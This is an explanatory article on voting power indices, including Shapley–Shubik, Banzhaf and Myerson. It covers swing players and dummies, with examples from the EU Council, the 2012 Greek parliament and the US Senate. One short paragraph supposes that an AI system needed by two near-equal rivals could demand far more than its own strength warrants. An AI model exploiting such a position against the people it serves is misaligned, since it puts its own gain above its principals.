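# Power indices and the leverage of a pivotal player in close contests

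## Two near-equal rivals and a third party that either one needs

A power index measures how far one member of a voting body can affect its decisions, given how many votes each member holds and how many are needed to win. Mathematicians, political scientists and lawyers have worked out such indices since the 1940s because a member's share of the votes is often a poor guide to its influence. In an assembly of 99 votes where a proposal needs 50 to pass, two large blocs might hold 49 and 48 votes and a small third party 2. No party can pass a proposal alone, but any two can do so together, since even the 48 and the 2 make exactly 50. The third party's 2 votes therefore count for as much as the largest bloc's 49 in passing a proposal.

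The members of a voting body are called players. A player's weight is the number of votes it commands, and the quota is the number of votes needed to win. The usual notation lists the quota first and then the weights, so the assembly of 99 is written [50; 49, 48, 2]. A winning coalition is any group of players on the same side whose combined weight reaches the quota, whether or not they have agreed to act together. It is minimal if losing any member would make it lose. In the assembly, all three pairs are minimal, but the coalition of all three players is not, because it would still win without any one of them. A player is pivotal when it can turn a losing side into a winning one by joining it.

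The economist Stefan Napel lists this same assembly in his survey *Voting Power* (2017). He points out that [50; 49, 48, 2] and [2; 1, 1, 1] describe the same game, because the same coalitions win if each player has one vote and two votes are needed. In his main example, the weights are 48, 37 and 15 percent under simple majority, and any pair again wins. The two larger players are 11 points apart, but the smallest player's 15 points more than cover that gap. Whether two rivals are close therefore depends on how the gap between them compares with the weight the third party can add.

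The margin is the difference in votes or strength between the two rivals, leaving out the third party. In the assembly of 99, it is one vote. A swing player is a third party that is too weak to win alone but could join either rival to form a majority. *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* (Riker, 1964) uses an assembly whose parties have 50, 49 and 1 votes, with 51 needed for a majority. The margin is again one vote, but the single-vote party is not a swing player, because it can complete a majority for the 50 but would leave the 49 one vote short. The larger rival can win with either of the other parties, while the smaller rival can win only with the larger one.

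A dummy, a player who has votes but is never pivotal, is at the bottom of the scale. Luxembourg was a dummy from 1958 to 1972 in the Council of Ministers of what is now the European Union. France, Germany and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had 2 each, and Luxembourg had 1, with a quota of 12. Since the other five members all had even numbers of votes, they could together cast 10 or 12 but never 11, the only total at which Luxembourg's vote would have made a difference. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, use this as their standard example of a dummy.

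In the assembly of 99, the small party has leverage because its two rivals are nearly equal, and it loses that leverage abruptly as the margin between them widens. If one vote moves from the second-largest bloc to the largest, the weights become 50, 47 and 2. The largest bloc can then win by itself, and the small party becomes a dummy even though it still has both its votes. Contests between armies or companies rarely have such a sharp threshold, since the stronger side sometimes loses, so a third party's leverage there should decline more gradually.

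People ask both questions about AI systems because two companies, armies or governments of about equal strength might want help from the same system, and that help might decide which one wins. The system, or whoever controls it, could then be in the position of the party with 2 votes, and might be able to demand far more than its own strength would suggest.

### What "leverage" can mean

"Leverage" is a loose word, and "power" is hardly better. William Riker, whose 50–49–1 example appears above, compared five formal definitions of power that social scientists had recently proposed. He found at least four distinct meanings, some of them incompatible, and admitted that his first impulse was to banish the term. The easiest way to avoid this confusion with a swing player is to distinguish between whether it decides the outcome, whether it gets a share of the gains, and whether anyone wants it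 as a partner.

A player's influence is how often the result would have been different if that player had voted the other way. This differs from how often the player ends up on the winning side, which can be luck. Under the 1958 rules, the six governments could vote yes or no in 64 possible ways. Felsenthal and Machover count Luxembourg on the winning side in 32 of them, though its vote never decided the outcome.

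A thought experiment also puts a price on influence. Suppose a council is about to vote on a bill that will make you a million pounds richer if it passes and a million poorer if it fails. You know the voting rule but nothing about the members' opinions, and one member offers to sell you its vote. The most you should pay is a million pounds multiplied by the chance that this vote decides the result, assuming each of the others is equally likely to vote yes or no. In the assembly of 99, the party with 2 votes decides the result whenever the two blocs disagree, which happens half the time, so its vote is worth up to £500,000 to you. The largest bloc's 49 votes are worth the same.

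This sense of leverage applies to computing voting power, to how a wider margin changes it, and to the value of extra strength when strength improves the odds of winning but doesn't guarantee it.

Power can also mean the share a player can expect of a prize that the winners divide, such as cabinet posts or a budget. Riker interpreted the best-known index, which Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published in 1954, in this way. The index measures a player's chance of being the last member a coalition needs to win. Riker presumed that this position is attractive because the last to join can control how the winners divide the winnings.

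Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, a history of the subject, call influence "I-power" and the expected share of a prize "P-power". One can change while the other stays the same, even when the players' roles are identical. If the quota in the assembly of 99 rises from 50 to 99, every proposal requires unanimity. The three players are still interchangeable, so a measure that divides one prize among them still gives each a third. But the small party's vote now matters only when both blocs are in favour, so its influence, the chance that its vote matters under random voting, falls from a half to a quarter.

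Scholars disagree about where the idea of a share of the gains applies. The sociologist James Coleman objected in 1971 that most votes produce nothing to divide, because a bill passes or fails and its consequences fall on winners and losers alike. His objection seems right for a resolution of the UN Security Council, one of Shapley's examples, but much weaker for a government in formation, where the partners do hand out ministries. Studying the share therefore means asking how parties use a deciding position in bargaining and what small parties have actually received, and an answer in one setting need not carry over to another.

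A small party's leverage also depends on whether either rival is willing to work with it. In a split of 49, 48 and 2, the two large blocs can still govern together, or agree never to deal with the small party, an arrangement that political scientists call a cordon sanitaire. Power indices deliberately leave this out, because they are *a priori* measures that describe the voting rule and ignore the members' opinions, friendships and feuds. Napel acknowledges that these circumstances may dominate the effects of the rule in a particular vote, and that knowing the distribution of *a priori* power may then help little in predicting the result. A party can be pivotal in half of all possible votes and still have no willing partner. The record of actual coalitions is therefore a better guide than the indices to whether a rival prefers the smallest sufficient ally and to what happens to parties that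 everyone refuses.

### Where the measures came from

People suspected that votes and power differ before any power index existed. Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate to the American constitutional convention of 1787, feared that each state's representatives would vote as a bloc, giving the large states power out of proportion to their size. In a pamphlet published the following year, he made a rough attempt to measure the effect. Felsenthal and Machover, who credit Riker with discovering Martin's attempt, checked his case with modern methods. They found that with 13 blocs of 10, 8, 8, 6, 6, 5, 5, 5, 4, 3, 3, 1 and 1 votes and a quota of 33, each state's influence would have been almost exactly proportional to its votes. Martin was right that power can be out of proportion to votes, though it was not in his own example. The large gap between weight and power in the assembly of 99 is due in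 good part to there being only three players.

Lionel Penrose, a British psychiatrist and geneticist, published the first properly scientific treatment of voting power in 1946. The United Nations had just been founded, and he wanted to know how many votes each nation should have in a world assembly. He assumed that everyone else votes at random and measured a voter's power by how far the chance of being on the winning side exceeds one half, which he observed is half the chance of casting the deciding vote. He concluded that a nation's voting power in the assembly should be proportional to the square root of the number of its voters, which favors large nations much less than a simple head count does. Hopes for the UN as a kind of world government faded with the Cold War, and scholars largely forgot the paper until the 1990s.

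*A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (Shapley and Shubik, 1954) applied to voting a method that Shapley had just developed for cooperative games, in which players can make binding agreements. The method assigns each player a value, usually read as what that player can expect to get out of the game. Shapley and Shubik said they wanted a measure that could expose, in advance, biases that the designers of a legislature may build in without intending or noticing them. They noted in a footnote that if a company has two large shareholders of equal size, the small holders have more power per share than the large ones, and they took this as a sign that the situation is highly unstable. They also claimed that any other way of assigning power must either agree with theirs or lead to logical inconsistency. According to Felsenthal and Machover, this claim was wrong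 because the proof behind it covers cooperative games in general and does not carry over to voting games alone. Few readers had reason to doubt the claim, however, because Penrose's work had been forgotten.

Riker's *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962) added a claim about behaviour, the size principle. It holds that coalitions grow only until they are just large enough to win, because members would rather not share the spoils with a partner they don't need.

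After the US Supreme Court ruled that one person's vote should be worth as much as another's, some local governments hoped to comply by giving representatives of larger districts more votes instead of redrawing the map. In 1965 the American lawyer John Banzhaf argued that this does not work, because a representative's power is not necessarily proportional to their number of votes. He measured a member's power by counting the voting combinations in which that member could change the outcome by changing its own vote, which is essentially Penrose's idea. New York's highest court took up his argument and told county boards to support weighted voting plans with computer analyses. Banzhaf (1968), in *One Man, 3.312 Votes*, applied the same method to presidential elections and calculated that a voter in New York State had 3.312 times the voting power of a voter elsewhere in the country.

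Banzhaf also answered the objection that his measure rests on the few combinations in which the result is close. He replied that those are the critical ones, and that people also measure a rope's strength at its breaking point. The analogy justifies looking at close cases but doesn't show how often they occur, which matters a great deal to a swing player hoping to be rewarded for its support.

Others rediscovered Penrose's measure after Banzhaf did. The political scientist Douglas Rae arrived at a closely related measure in 1969, and Coleman at two variants in 1971, apparently without knowing of Banzhaf's work. In 1980 the philosopher Brian Barry dismissed the Banzhaf index as "a mere gimmick" and proposed his own measure, which turned out to be Penrose's original. Felsenthal and Machover attribute the repetition to researchers not knowing one another's work. That is plausible, since Penrose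 was a geneticist, Banzhaf a lawyer and Coleman a sociologist, and they had little reason to read the same journals. The idea is also simple enough that anyone who asks how often a vote changes the outcome will probably reach it.

Scholars long confused influence with shares of a prize, and criticised measures of one for failing to measure the other. Felsenthal and Machover, who had also confused the two, held in 1995 that the Shapley–Shubik index was the only reasonable one. They withdrew the claim three years later, after separating the two ideas.

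Two measures remain in general use. The Banzhaf index counts the combinations of other players in which a player's vote is decisive, and the Shapley–Shubik index counts the orders of joining in which a player completes a winning coalition. Dubey and Shapley (1979), in *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index*, call them comparable but not equivalent. Both divide power equally in the assembly of 99, since any sensible count will treat three interchangeable players alike. They differ in Riker's assembly of 50, 49 and 1, where the Shapley–Shubik index gives the largest bloc two thirds of the power and the Banzhaf index, rescaled to sum to one, gives it three fifths.

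## How to compute voting power with the Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices

The Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices give the same result for the assembly of 99 but different results for Riker's assembly of 50, 49 and 1. Computing either index involves listing the players, setting their weights and the quota, listing the winning coalitions, and counting how often each player is pivotal. The indices differ only in how they do this counting, which explains their different results for Riker's assembly.

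A player is anyone who casts a block of votes as a unit, and the choice of players affects the indices. Suppose the small party in the assembly of 99 splits into two independent members with one vote each, making the game [50; 49, 48, 1, 1]. The 49-vote bloc can now win with either of them, while the 48-vote bloc needs both. The largest bloc's Banzhaf index rises from 1/2 to 3/4 and the second bloc's falls from 1/2 to 1/4, although neither has gained or lost a vote.

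The quota has to be more than half of all the votes, since otherwise two opposing sides could both win. Some rules can be expressed as weights and a quota even though they weren't written that way. Napel points out that the UN Security Council, if nobody abstains, works like a body in which each permanent member has 7 votes, each of the ten others has 1, and 39 votes win. Other rules, such as the American system of House, Senate, Vice-President and President, can't be expressed this way, so the only option is to list the winning coalitions directly.

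### Counting the pivots

A and B are the blocs with 49 and 48 votes, and C is the small party. Three players can form eight coalitions, counting the empty one, and four of these win: A and B with 97 votes, A and C with 51, B and C with 50, and all three with 99. The rest of the calculation doesn't use the weights, so the equivalent game [2; 1, 1, 1] has the same indices. *The Complexity of Power-Index Comparison* (Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra, 2008) gives another example with the same indices, where the weights are 8, 7 and 2 and the quota is 9.

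For the Banzhaf index, go through every combination of the other players and ask whether the player turns it from losing to winning. C faces four combinations. If C joins nobody, it has 2 votes and loses. If it joins A alone or B alone, it completes a majority. If A and B are already together, they have won without it. C is therefore pivotal in two cases out of four, and its index is 1/2. The same count gives 1/2 for A and for B. As a formula,

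$$\text{Banzhaf}_i = \frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \big[\, v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \,\big]$$

Here $i$ is the player in question, $N$ is the set of all players and $n$ is their number. The sum runs over every combination $S$ of the other players, including the empty one. $v(S)$ is 1 if $S$ wins and 0 if it loses, so the bracket is 1 when adding $i$ turns $S$ from losing to winning and 0 otherwise. Each of the other $n-1$ players is either in or out of $S$, so there are $2^{n-1}$ combinations, and dividing by that number gives the share of them in which $i$ is pivotal.

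The Shapley–Shubik index is instead based on the orders in which players can join. For every possible order, we add the players one at a time and note who brings the running total up to the quota.

| Order of joining | Running total | Pivotal player |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 49, 97 | B |
| A, C, B | 49, 51 | C |
| B, A, C | 48, 97 | A |
| B, C, A | 48, 50 | C |
| C, A, B | 2, 51 | A |
| C, B, A | 2, 50 | B |

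Each player is pivotal in two orders out of six, so each has an index of 1/3. The formula groups together orders that have the same players ahead of $i$:

$$\text{Shapley–Shubik}_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{s!\,(n-s-1)!}{n!} \big[\, v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \,\big]$$

Here $s$ is the number of players in $S$, and the exclamation mark means multiplying a whole number by every smaller one down to 1, so $3! = 3 \times 2 \times 1 = 6$ (and $0! = 1$ by convention). The $s$ players ahead of $i$ can arrive in $s!$ orders, the $n-s-1$ players behind it in $(n-s-1)!$ orders, and all $n$ players in $n!$ orders. For C, the combinations "A alone" and "B alone" each contribute $1! \times 1!/3! = 1/6$, which gives 1/3 again.

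Suppose a 100-seat body has a quota of 51, and A holds 50 seats, B holds 30 and C holds 20. A wins with B, with C or with both, but B and C together have only 50 seats. The simplest weighted game with the same winning coalitions is [3; 2, 1, 1], which is also the game in Riker's assembly. A is pivotal in every order except the two in which it comes first, so its Shapley–Shubik index is 4/6, or 2/3. In those two orders the second player is pivotal, so B and C have an index of 1/6 each.

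For the Banzhaf index, A is pivotal when it joins B, C or both, which is three of the four possible combinations of the other two players. B and C are each pivotal only when they join A alone. The indices are therefore 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4. Dividing each by their total, 5/4, gives the rescaled values 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5.

Rescaling makes players easier to compare, but Napel warns of a drawback. The 3/4 is the chance that A's vote decides the result if the others vote at random, but the rescaled 3/5 is not the probability of any event. Rescaling also hides how much influence players would lose under a unanimity rule in the assembly of 99, because each player's rescaled index would stay at 1/3.

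B has 50% more seats than C in this body but the same power. C is not a swing player here, for the same reason as in Riker's assembly. Its index of 1/6 comes entirely from being one of two partners A could use, and the index does not show that A is C's only possible partner.

### Deciding which coalitions are possible

People most often go wrong in the third step, when they list the winning coalitions only by adding up votes. In the assembly of 99, that list includes A and B, who together have 97 votes and don't need C. If A and B are rivals who would never join each other, the pair doesn't belong on the list.

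Two rows of the table of orders then change. When A and B arrive first, in either order, they no longer form a winning coalition until C arrives. C is now pivotal in four of the six orders, so its Shapley–Shubik index rises from 1/3 to 2/3, while A and B drop to 1/6 each. C's Banzhaf index rises from 1/2 to 3/4. With 2 votes out of 99, C is now in the same position as the party with 50 seats in the second example, because no coalition can win without it.

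This calculation follows a method Roger Myerson published in 1977. The analyst draws a link between each pair of players who are willing to deal with each other, and counts a coalition only if links connect all its members, directly or through other members. The Shapley–Shubik index of the resulting game is the Myerson index. A, B and C still count as a coalition because C links the two rivals.

If A and B refuse even that, only two coalitions remain, A with C and B with C. The standard formulas no longer work because adding a player can now turn a winning coalition into an impossible one. The Deegan–Packel index, which Napel also describes, still works because it treats every minimal winning coalition as equally likely and divides the power equally among its members. Under this index, C's share rises from 1/3 to only 1/2. C gains under all of these methods when its rivals won't deal with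 each other, but the size of the gain depends on how the analyst models the refusal.

The Greek election of May 2012 shows how much the step can matter. Seven parties entered the 300-seat parliament, where a majority was 151. The centre-right ND had 108 seats and the centre-left PASOK had 41, so together they were two short. The moderate party DIMAR had 19. Koki and Leonardos (2018), in *Coalitions & Voting Power in the Greek Parliament of 2012*, first computed the ordinary Shapley–Shubik index, which was 0.06 for both DIMAR and the far-right GD, a party with no prospect of joining any government. They then used the parties' public statements to link DIMAR to ND, PASOK and the radical-left SYRIZA, and GD to no other party. With these links, GD's index fell to zero and DIMAR's, by their calculation, rose to 0.22.

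Their own links imply a larger rise than that. Without DIMAR, ND and PASOK stopped at 149 seats, and SYRIZA and its two other possible partners at 111, so no connected group could reach 151. A party that every majority needs cannot have a lower index than anyone else, yet Koki and Leonardos put ND at 0.32. Applying the method to the seats and links they list gives DIMAR 0.45 and ND 0.25. (The same calculation does reproduce their figures for the second election that June, when ND and PASOK had 162 seats between them and DIMAR's index was 0.12.)

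The choice of links is also debatable. Koki and Leonardos linked the communist KKE to SYRIZA because many KKE voters were moving to SYRIZA, even though KKE had officially rejected any cooperation. Removing that link raises ND's power from 0.25 to 0.42 and leaves DIMAR's at about 0.42. An analyst estimating a third party's power should probably spend more time on which parties would cooperate than on which index to use.

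### Influence, prizes and how the others vote

The usual rule, based on Felsenthal and Machover's distinction, is to use the Banzhaf index for influence over a decision and the Shapley–Shubik index for an expected share of a prize. The sums of the indices suggest why. In the assembly of 99, the three Banzhaf indices add up to 3/2 because more than one player can be decisive at once. If A and C vote yes and B votes no, for example, either A or C could reverse the result by switching. The sum is the average number of decisive players, which need not be one. Part of the confusion that Felsenthal and Machover describe was adding up influence as if it were money. In the Shapley–Shubik index, exactly one player is pivotal in each order, so the shares always add up to one, as the shares of a fixed prize must.

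Each index also assumes something about how the other players vote. The Banzhaf index keeps Penrose's assumption that each player independently votes yes with probability 1/2. The Shapley–Shubik index can be derived by assuming that each proposal has a general appeal $p$, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and that every player votes yes with probability $p$. Philip Straffin worked out this comparison, as Napel reports. Players in the Shapley–Shubik model tend to agree because a proposal's appeal is the same for all of them.

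C decides the result whenever A and B disagree, so the two indices differ for a swing player only in how often they assume this happens. The Banzhaf index assumes independent coin tosses, so A and B disagree half the time and C's index is 1/2. The Shapley–Shubik index assumes that both vote yes with the same probability $p$, so they disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, which averages 1/3 over all values of $p$. If A and B oppose each other on every vote, C's influence is 1. Neither index describes such determined rivals, and Shapley–Shubik is further off because it assumes that players lean the same way. Real rivals usually fall somewhere between these cases, since even bitter opponents in a parliament vote together on much routine business.

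The rule for choosing between the indices is also a simplification. Napel gives a second interpretation of the Shapley–Shubik index that doesn't involve a prize. Suppose the players' favourite policies fall at random points on a line, such as a left–right scale, and a simple majority chooses. The policy that no other can beat is the favourite of the player in the middle, counting by weight, and the index is each player's chance of being that player. He therefore recommends Banzhaf when an outsider puts a fixed proposal to the vote, and Shapley–Shubik when the members shape the proposal themselves. This interpretation has the same limitation when the two rivals are always at opposite ends, because C is then always in the middle and its chance of getting its favourite policy is 1.

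When members are dividing a sum of money, Napel prefers another measure, the nucleolus. It picks the division that makes the largest complaint by any coalition as small as possible, where a complaint is what the coalition could win by itself minus what its members receive. In the assembly of 99, the nucleolus gives each player a third. If A and B will never join each other, it gives C the entire prize, while the Shapley–Shubik index gives C 2/3. C gets everything because B and C could share any amount left to A by dealing with each other instead, and A and C could do the same with any amount left to B. An index of 2/3 is therefore a doubtful forecast of C's share, even in theory, because counting pivots leaves out the threat to deal with someone else.

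Theory has not settled which index is better, and independent evidence about who has power is rare. Companies provide some, because investors have long-standing views about how large a shareholding gives control. In *An Empirical Comparison of the Performance of Classical Power Indices*, Leech computed both indices for 444 large British companies in which no shareholder had a majority. A classic American study of the 1930s had put the threshold for working control at around 20 percent of the votes, and the London Stock Exchange used 30 percent. Leech reasoned that the largest shareholder's index should often be close to 1 when the holding is above 20 percent, and almost always when it is above 30 percent.

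The Banzhaf index, in its rescaled form, did much better. In the 19 companies whose largest holder had more than 40 percent, it exceeded 0.95 in 18, whereas the Shapley–Shubik index passed 0.9 in only three or four. The clearest contrast is between Sun Life and Liberty, whose largest shareholders each had about 22 percent. The next largest holder had 3.5 percent at Sun Life and about 22 percent at Liberty. The Banzhaf index for the largest holder was at least 0.98 at Sun Life and between 0.20 and 0.23 at Liberty. The Shapley–Shubik index was 0.28 at Sun Life and 0.25 at Liberty, a small difference given that Liberty's two largest shareholders had about equal holdings.

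The probability models explain most of this. If hundreds of small shareholders vote independently, their votes nearly cancel out and a block of 22 percent decides the outcome. If they all lean the same way, as in the Shapley–Shubik model, they can easily outvote the block. Leech concluded from the evidence that Shapley–Shubik should be rejected as a measure of shareholder power, and he found no reason to reject Banzhaf.

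That is good evidence about influence, though it depends on investors being right about who controls a company. It is weak evidence about prizes, because Leech assumed that good corporate governance stops a powerful shareholder from taking more than its share of the profits, and he noted that the approach would give absurd results for a vote on dividing them. The test is also weaker for a contest between two blocs and one small party, because there are not many small voters whose votes cancel each other out.

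### Larger bodies

With more than a handful of players, the counting needs a computer. The simplest method, direct enumeration, checks every coalition. Napel describes a convenient way to do this by counting up from zero in binary and reading each digit as one player, with 1 for in and 0 for out. With three players, the numbers from 0 to 7 cover all eight coalitions, and 101 stands for A and C without B. The work doubles with each extra player. A body of 30 has more than 500 million combinations for each player to join, and direct enumeration is far too slow for the companies in Leech's study, which each have around 300 shareholders or more even on his most concentrated assumption.

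Generating functions avoid most of this work by counting totals. To find C's Banzhaf index in the assembly of 99, write one factor for each other player, with that player's weight as the exponent, and multiply out:

$$(1 + x^{49})(1 + x^{48}) = 1 + x^{48} + x^{49} + x^{97}$$

Each term stands for one combination of A and B, and its exponent is the number of votes they have together. C is pivotal when the others have 48 or 49 votes, enough to win with C's 2 votes but not without them. Two of the four terms meet this condition, which gives 1/2. This method is quicker than listing every coalition because many coalitions share the same total. The American Electoral College has more than two thousand trillion possible coalitions if every state and the District of Columbia votes as a unit, but with 538 votes it has at most 539 different totals. The Shapley–Shubik index can be computed the same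 way, with a second variable to track the number of players in each coalition.

Random sampling is the easiest method to program. The computer draws coalitions or orders at random and records how often each player is pivotal. With 10,000 draws, the estimate of an index whose true value is 1/2 is typically within about half a percentage point of that value, and reducing the error tenfold takes 100 times as many draws. The method is less useful for very weak players, who may be pivotal only a few times in the sample.

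The Banzhaf index also has a shortcut for bodies with a few large players and many tiny ones. Under the Banzhaf model the tiny players split almost evenly, so the analyst can leave them out and subtract half their combined votes from the quota. If the quota is 50 percent, two blocs have 40 and 38 percent, a third party has 6 percent, and thousands of individuals share the remaining 16, the game reduces to [42; 40, 38, 6]. Any pair wins, so the party with 6 percent has the same influence as either bloc.

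This works only if the rest are tiny. At Liberty, two shareholders had about 22 percent each and the third-largest had 8.9 percent. Leech put the third-largest holder's Shapley–Shubik index at 0.09 and its Banzhaf index at 0.11 to 0.13, only slightly above its share of the votes. Its position between two equal shareholders gave it little extra power because other holders of middling size, including one with 5 percent, could also have decided a vote between the two.

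No known method is fast for every set of weights. If one player has a weight of 1 and the quota is $q + 1$, that player is pivotal exactly when the votes of the other coalition members add up to $q$, so computing its index means counting how many subsets of a list of numbers have a given sum. This counting problem is #P-complete, so a fast general method for it would also give a fast way to count the solutions of any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra proved that, for both indices, deciding in which of two voting games a player has the higher index is also intractable in general, in a closely related sense.

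Computing either index is difficult when there are many players and their weights are numbers with many digits, so that almost every coalition has a different total. Ordinary parliaments and councils have far fewer possible totals. A parliament of 300 seats has at most 301, so a laptop can compute either index for all its parties almost instantly.

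## How a widening margin removes a small party's voting power

A party can hold seats and vote on every bill while its power is exactly zero on both indices. Armijos-Toro, Alonso-Meijide and Mosquera (2024), in *Mergeable weighted majority games and characterizations of some power indices*, call such a party a null player, another name for a dummy, and define it as one that belongs to no minimal winning coalition. This is equivalent to never being pivotal. If a party turns a losing group into a winning one, removing one at a time the members that the enlarged group can win without leaves a minimal winning coalition. That coalition must include the party, because the group was losing before the party joined and can't win with fewer of the same members. Conversely, any member of a minimal winning coalition is pivotal for the rest of that coalition.

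The dummies are the parties that appear in no minimal winning coalition. In [50; 25, 25, 25, 24], any two of the parties with 25 votes can win together, but 25 and 24 make only 49. The fourth party is therefore a dummy, even though it has 24 percent of the votes and just one vote fewer than each of the others. Merging two dummies produces another dummy, because a losing coalition still loses after adding the first and then the second.

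### Two blocs and one small party

Write $a$ for the votes of the larger bloc, $b$ for those of the smaller bloc and $w$ for those of the third party. Under simple majority, the smaller bloc and the third party win together if they outnumber the larger bloc, so the condition is

$$b + w > a, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad a - b < w.$$

The third party is a swing player exactly when the margin between the two blocs is smaller than its weight, because the larger bloc then can't win alone but can win with the third party. If the margin is larger than the third party's weight, the larger bloc has a majority by itself and the third party is a dummy. If the two are equal, the third party can help only the larger bloc, as in Riker's assembly of 50, 49 and 1.

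In a 100-seat house with a quota of 51 and a third party of 4 seats, the Shapley–Shubik indices change as follows. The last column uses Myerson's method from the previous section, with the small party linked to each bloc and the blocs not linked to each other.

| Seats | Margin | Larger bloc | Smaller bloc | Small party | Small party, if the blocs never join each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
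| 48, 48, 4 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 49, 47, 4 | 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 50, 46, 4 | 4 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| 51, 45, 4 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The small party has the same power whether the margin between the two blocs is zero or two seats, but it loses all of that power when the margin reaches four. A poll showing that one bloc has edged ahead is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the small party has become weaker. However, the party is a swing player in only three of the 97 ways to divide the other 96 seats between the blocs.

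The smaller bloc's index falls along with the small party's. With 46 seats it has no more power than the party with 4, and with 45 it is a dummy too. In the terms used in *The Mathematics of Power*, a set of teaching slides from the University of Kansas, the larger bloc has veto power at 50 seats, because the others can't reach the quota without it, and is a dictator at 51.

At a margin of 4 (the third row), the party can no longer threaten to put the smaller bloc in power, since 46 and 4 make only 50. If the blocs refuse to join each other, its index is still 1/2, because the larger bloc has no other possible partner. The small drop in the index therefore understates the leverage the party has lost.

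The margin rule holds only for a simple majority. For a general quota $q$, the party is a swing player if each bloc has fewer than $q$ votes but at least $q - w$, so both rivals must be just short of winning, not merely close to each other. The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy gives an example in which a smaller margin takes power away. Five players have 5, 4, 1, 1 and 1 votes, and 8 votes win. The player with 5 votes can win with the three one-vote players, which gives each of those three 5 percent of the rescaled Banzhaf index. If the largest player loses a vote, the two rivals are tied at 4, and either can reach only 7 with the three small players, who all become dummies.

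### A second small party

A party can also be larger than the gap between the blocs and still be a dummy. Suppose the seats are 46, 44, 7 and 3, again with a quota of 51. The smallest party's 3 seats exceed the gap of 2, so under the rule for three parties it could decide the result. But the two blocs now hold only 90 seats between them, which leaves the larger 5 short of a majority and the smaller 7 short. The party with 7 seats can make up either shortfall by itself, while the party with 3 is too small to make up either. The indices are 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 0.

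In the next table, one seat at a time moves from the smaller bloc to the larger, while the two small parties' seats stay the same.

| Seats | Larger bloc | Smaller bloc | Party with 7 | Party with 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46, 44, 7, 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 47, 43, 7, 3 | 5/12 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| 48, 42, 7, 3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 49, 41, 7, 3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 50, 40, 7, 3 | 3/4 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
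| 51, 39, 7, 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The party with 7 seats loses power as the margin widens, as the three-party case suggests. The party with 3 seats starts with no power, gains some, and then loses it. When the larger bloc has 48 seats, it is 3 short of a majority, so either small party can give it one. The smaller bloc is 9 short and needs both.

Seats of 47, 43, 6 and 4 give indices of 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6, the same as in the third row. Compared with the first row, the margin between the blocs has doubled from 2 to 4 and the smallest party has one more seat. The smallest party's index has risen from zero to 1/6, equal to that of the bloc with 43 seats.

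When none of four parties has half the seats or more, the smallest has power exactly when it and the largest party together have at least as many seats as the other two. Equivalently, the gap between the two largest parties must be at least as wide as the gap between the two smallest. In the first row these gaps are 2 and 4, so the smallest party is a dummy. At 47, 43, 6 and 4 the gaps are 4 and 2, so the smallest party has power. A very close contest therefore favours only the larger of two potential kingmakers. A small party can't judge its position from the margin alone, because it also needs to know which other parties could fill the gap.

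### Dummies in real voting bodies

Parties with a considerable share of the seats in a parliament are sometimes dummies, meaning they have no voting power. In *Voting Weights and Formateur Advantages in the Formation of Coalition Governments*, Ansolabehere, Snyder and colleagues (2003) studied parliaments in 14 countries between 1946 and 2001 in which no party had a majority. For each parliament, they listed the possible coalitions and looked for the smallest whole-number weights that would leave the same coalitions winning. Seats of 6, 5, 5 and 1, for example, reduce to weights of 1, 1, 1 and 0. Their data contain a cluster of parties with a weight of zero, some of which had as much as 10 percent of the seats.

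They calculated weight shares because earlier researchers had measured bargaining strength by seat shares, which are only a rough guide. The two measures were closely related overall, sharing about 78 percent of their variation. Some of the worst errors involve dummies, the parties that no coalition needs, because seat shares can make a dummy with a tenth of the chamber look like a useful partner. The calculation is based only on numbers, though, and a government may still invite a dummy in for other reasons, such as insurance against rebels in its own ranks.

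In 1964 the Board of Supervisors of Nassau County, New York, had an even larger dummy. Its six members had votes based on the number of voters in their districts: 31 for each of Hempstead's two districts, 28 for Oyster Bay, 21 for North Hempstead, and 2 each for Long Beach and Glen Cove. Passing a motion took 58 votes, so any two of the three largest districts could pass one. The other three could never affect the result, even though North Hempstead had 18 percent of the votes, because their 25 votes and the 31 of a Hempstead district made only 56.

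The margin between the two largest members was zero, which favours a small third party, in this case Oyster Bay. With 28 votes, it had the same power as either Hempstead district if the two Hempstead supervisors voted independently. If they voted together, their 62 votes made Oyster Bay a dummy as well.

Luxembourg, the dummy in the 1958 Council of Ministers, [12; 4, 4, 4, 2, 2, 1], gained power when Britain, Denmark and Ireland joined in 1973. As the Institute for Mathematics and Democracy explains, the Community multiplied the other founders' votes by 2.5 but only doubled Luxembourg's. The four largest members then had 10 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands 5, Denmark and Ireland 3, and Luxembourg 2, and the quota was 41.

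Luxembourg's share of the votes had fallen from 1 in 17 to 2 in 58, yet it was no longer a dummy. The four largest members together had 40 votes, one short of a majority, and Luxembourg could supply the missing vote. It was pivotal in 5 of the 256 possible combinations of the other eight members, or about 2 percent, so its power was still tiny. In all five, the others had exactly 40 votes, so a single vote would have given Luxembourg the same power as two. Its power came entirely from the new totals the others could reach.

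### The United States Senate

The Senate has 100 members, and the vice-president votes only to break a tie. In 2001 each party had 50 senators, and a Republican vice-president gave the Republicans control. Jim Jeffords, a Republican senator from Vermont, then left the party to become an independent. The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy counts the vice-president with the Republicans and describes the new division as 50–50–1, or [51; 50, 50, 1]. Neither side could win a party-line vote without Jeffords, and the institute concludes that he had "all the power".

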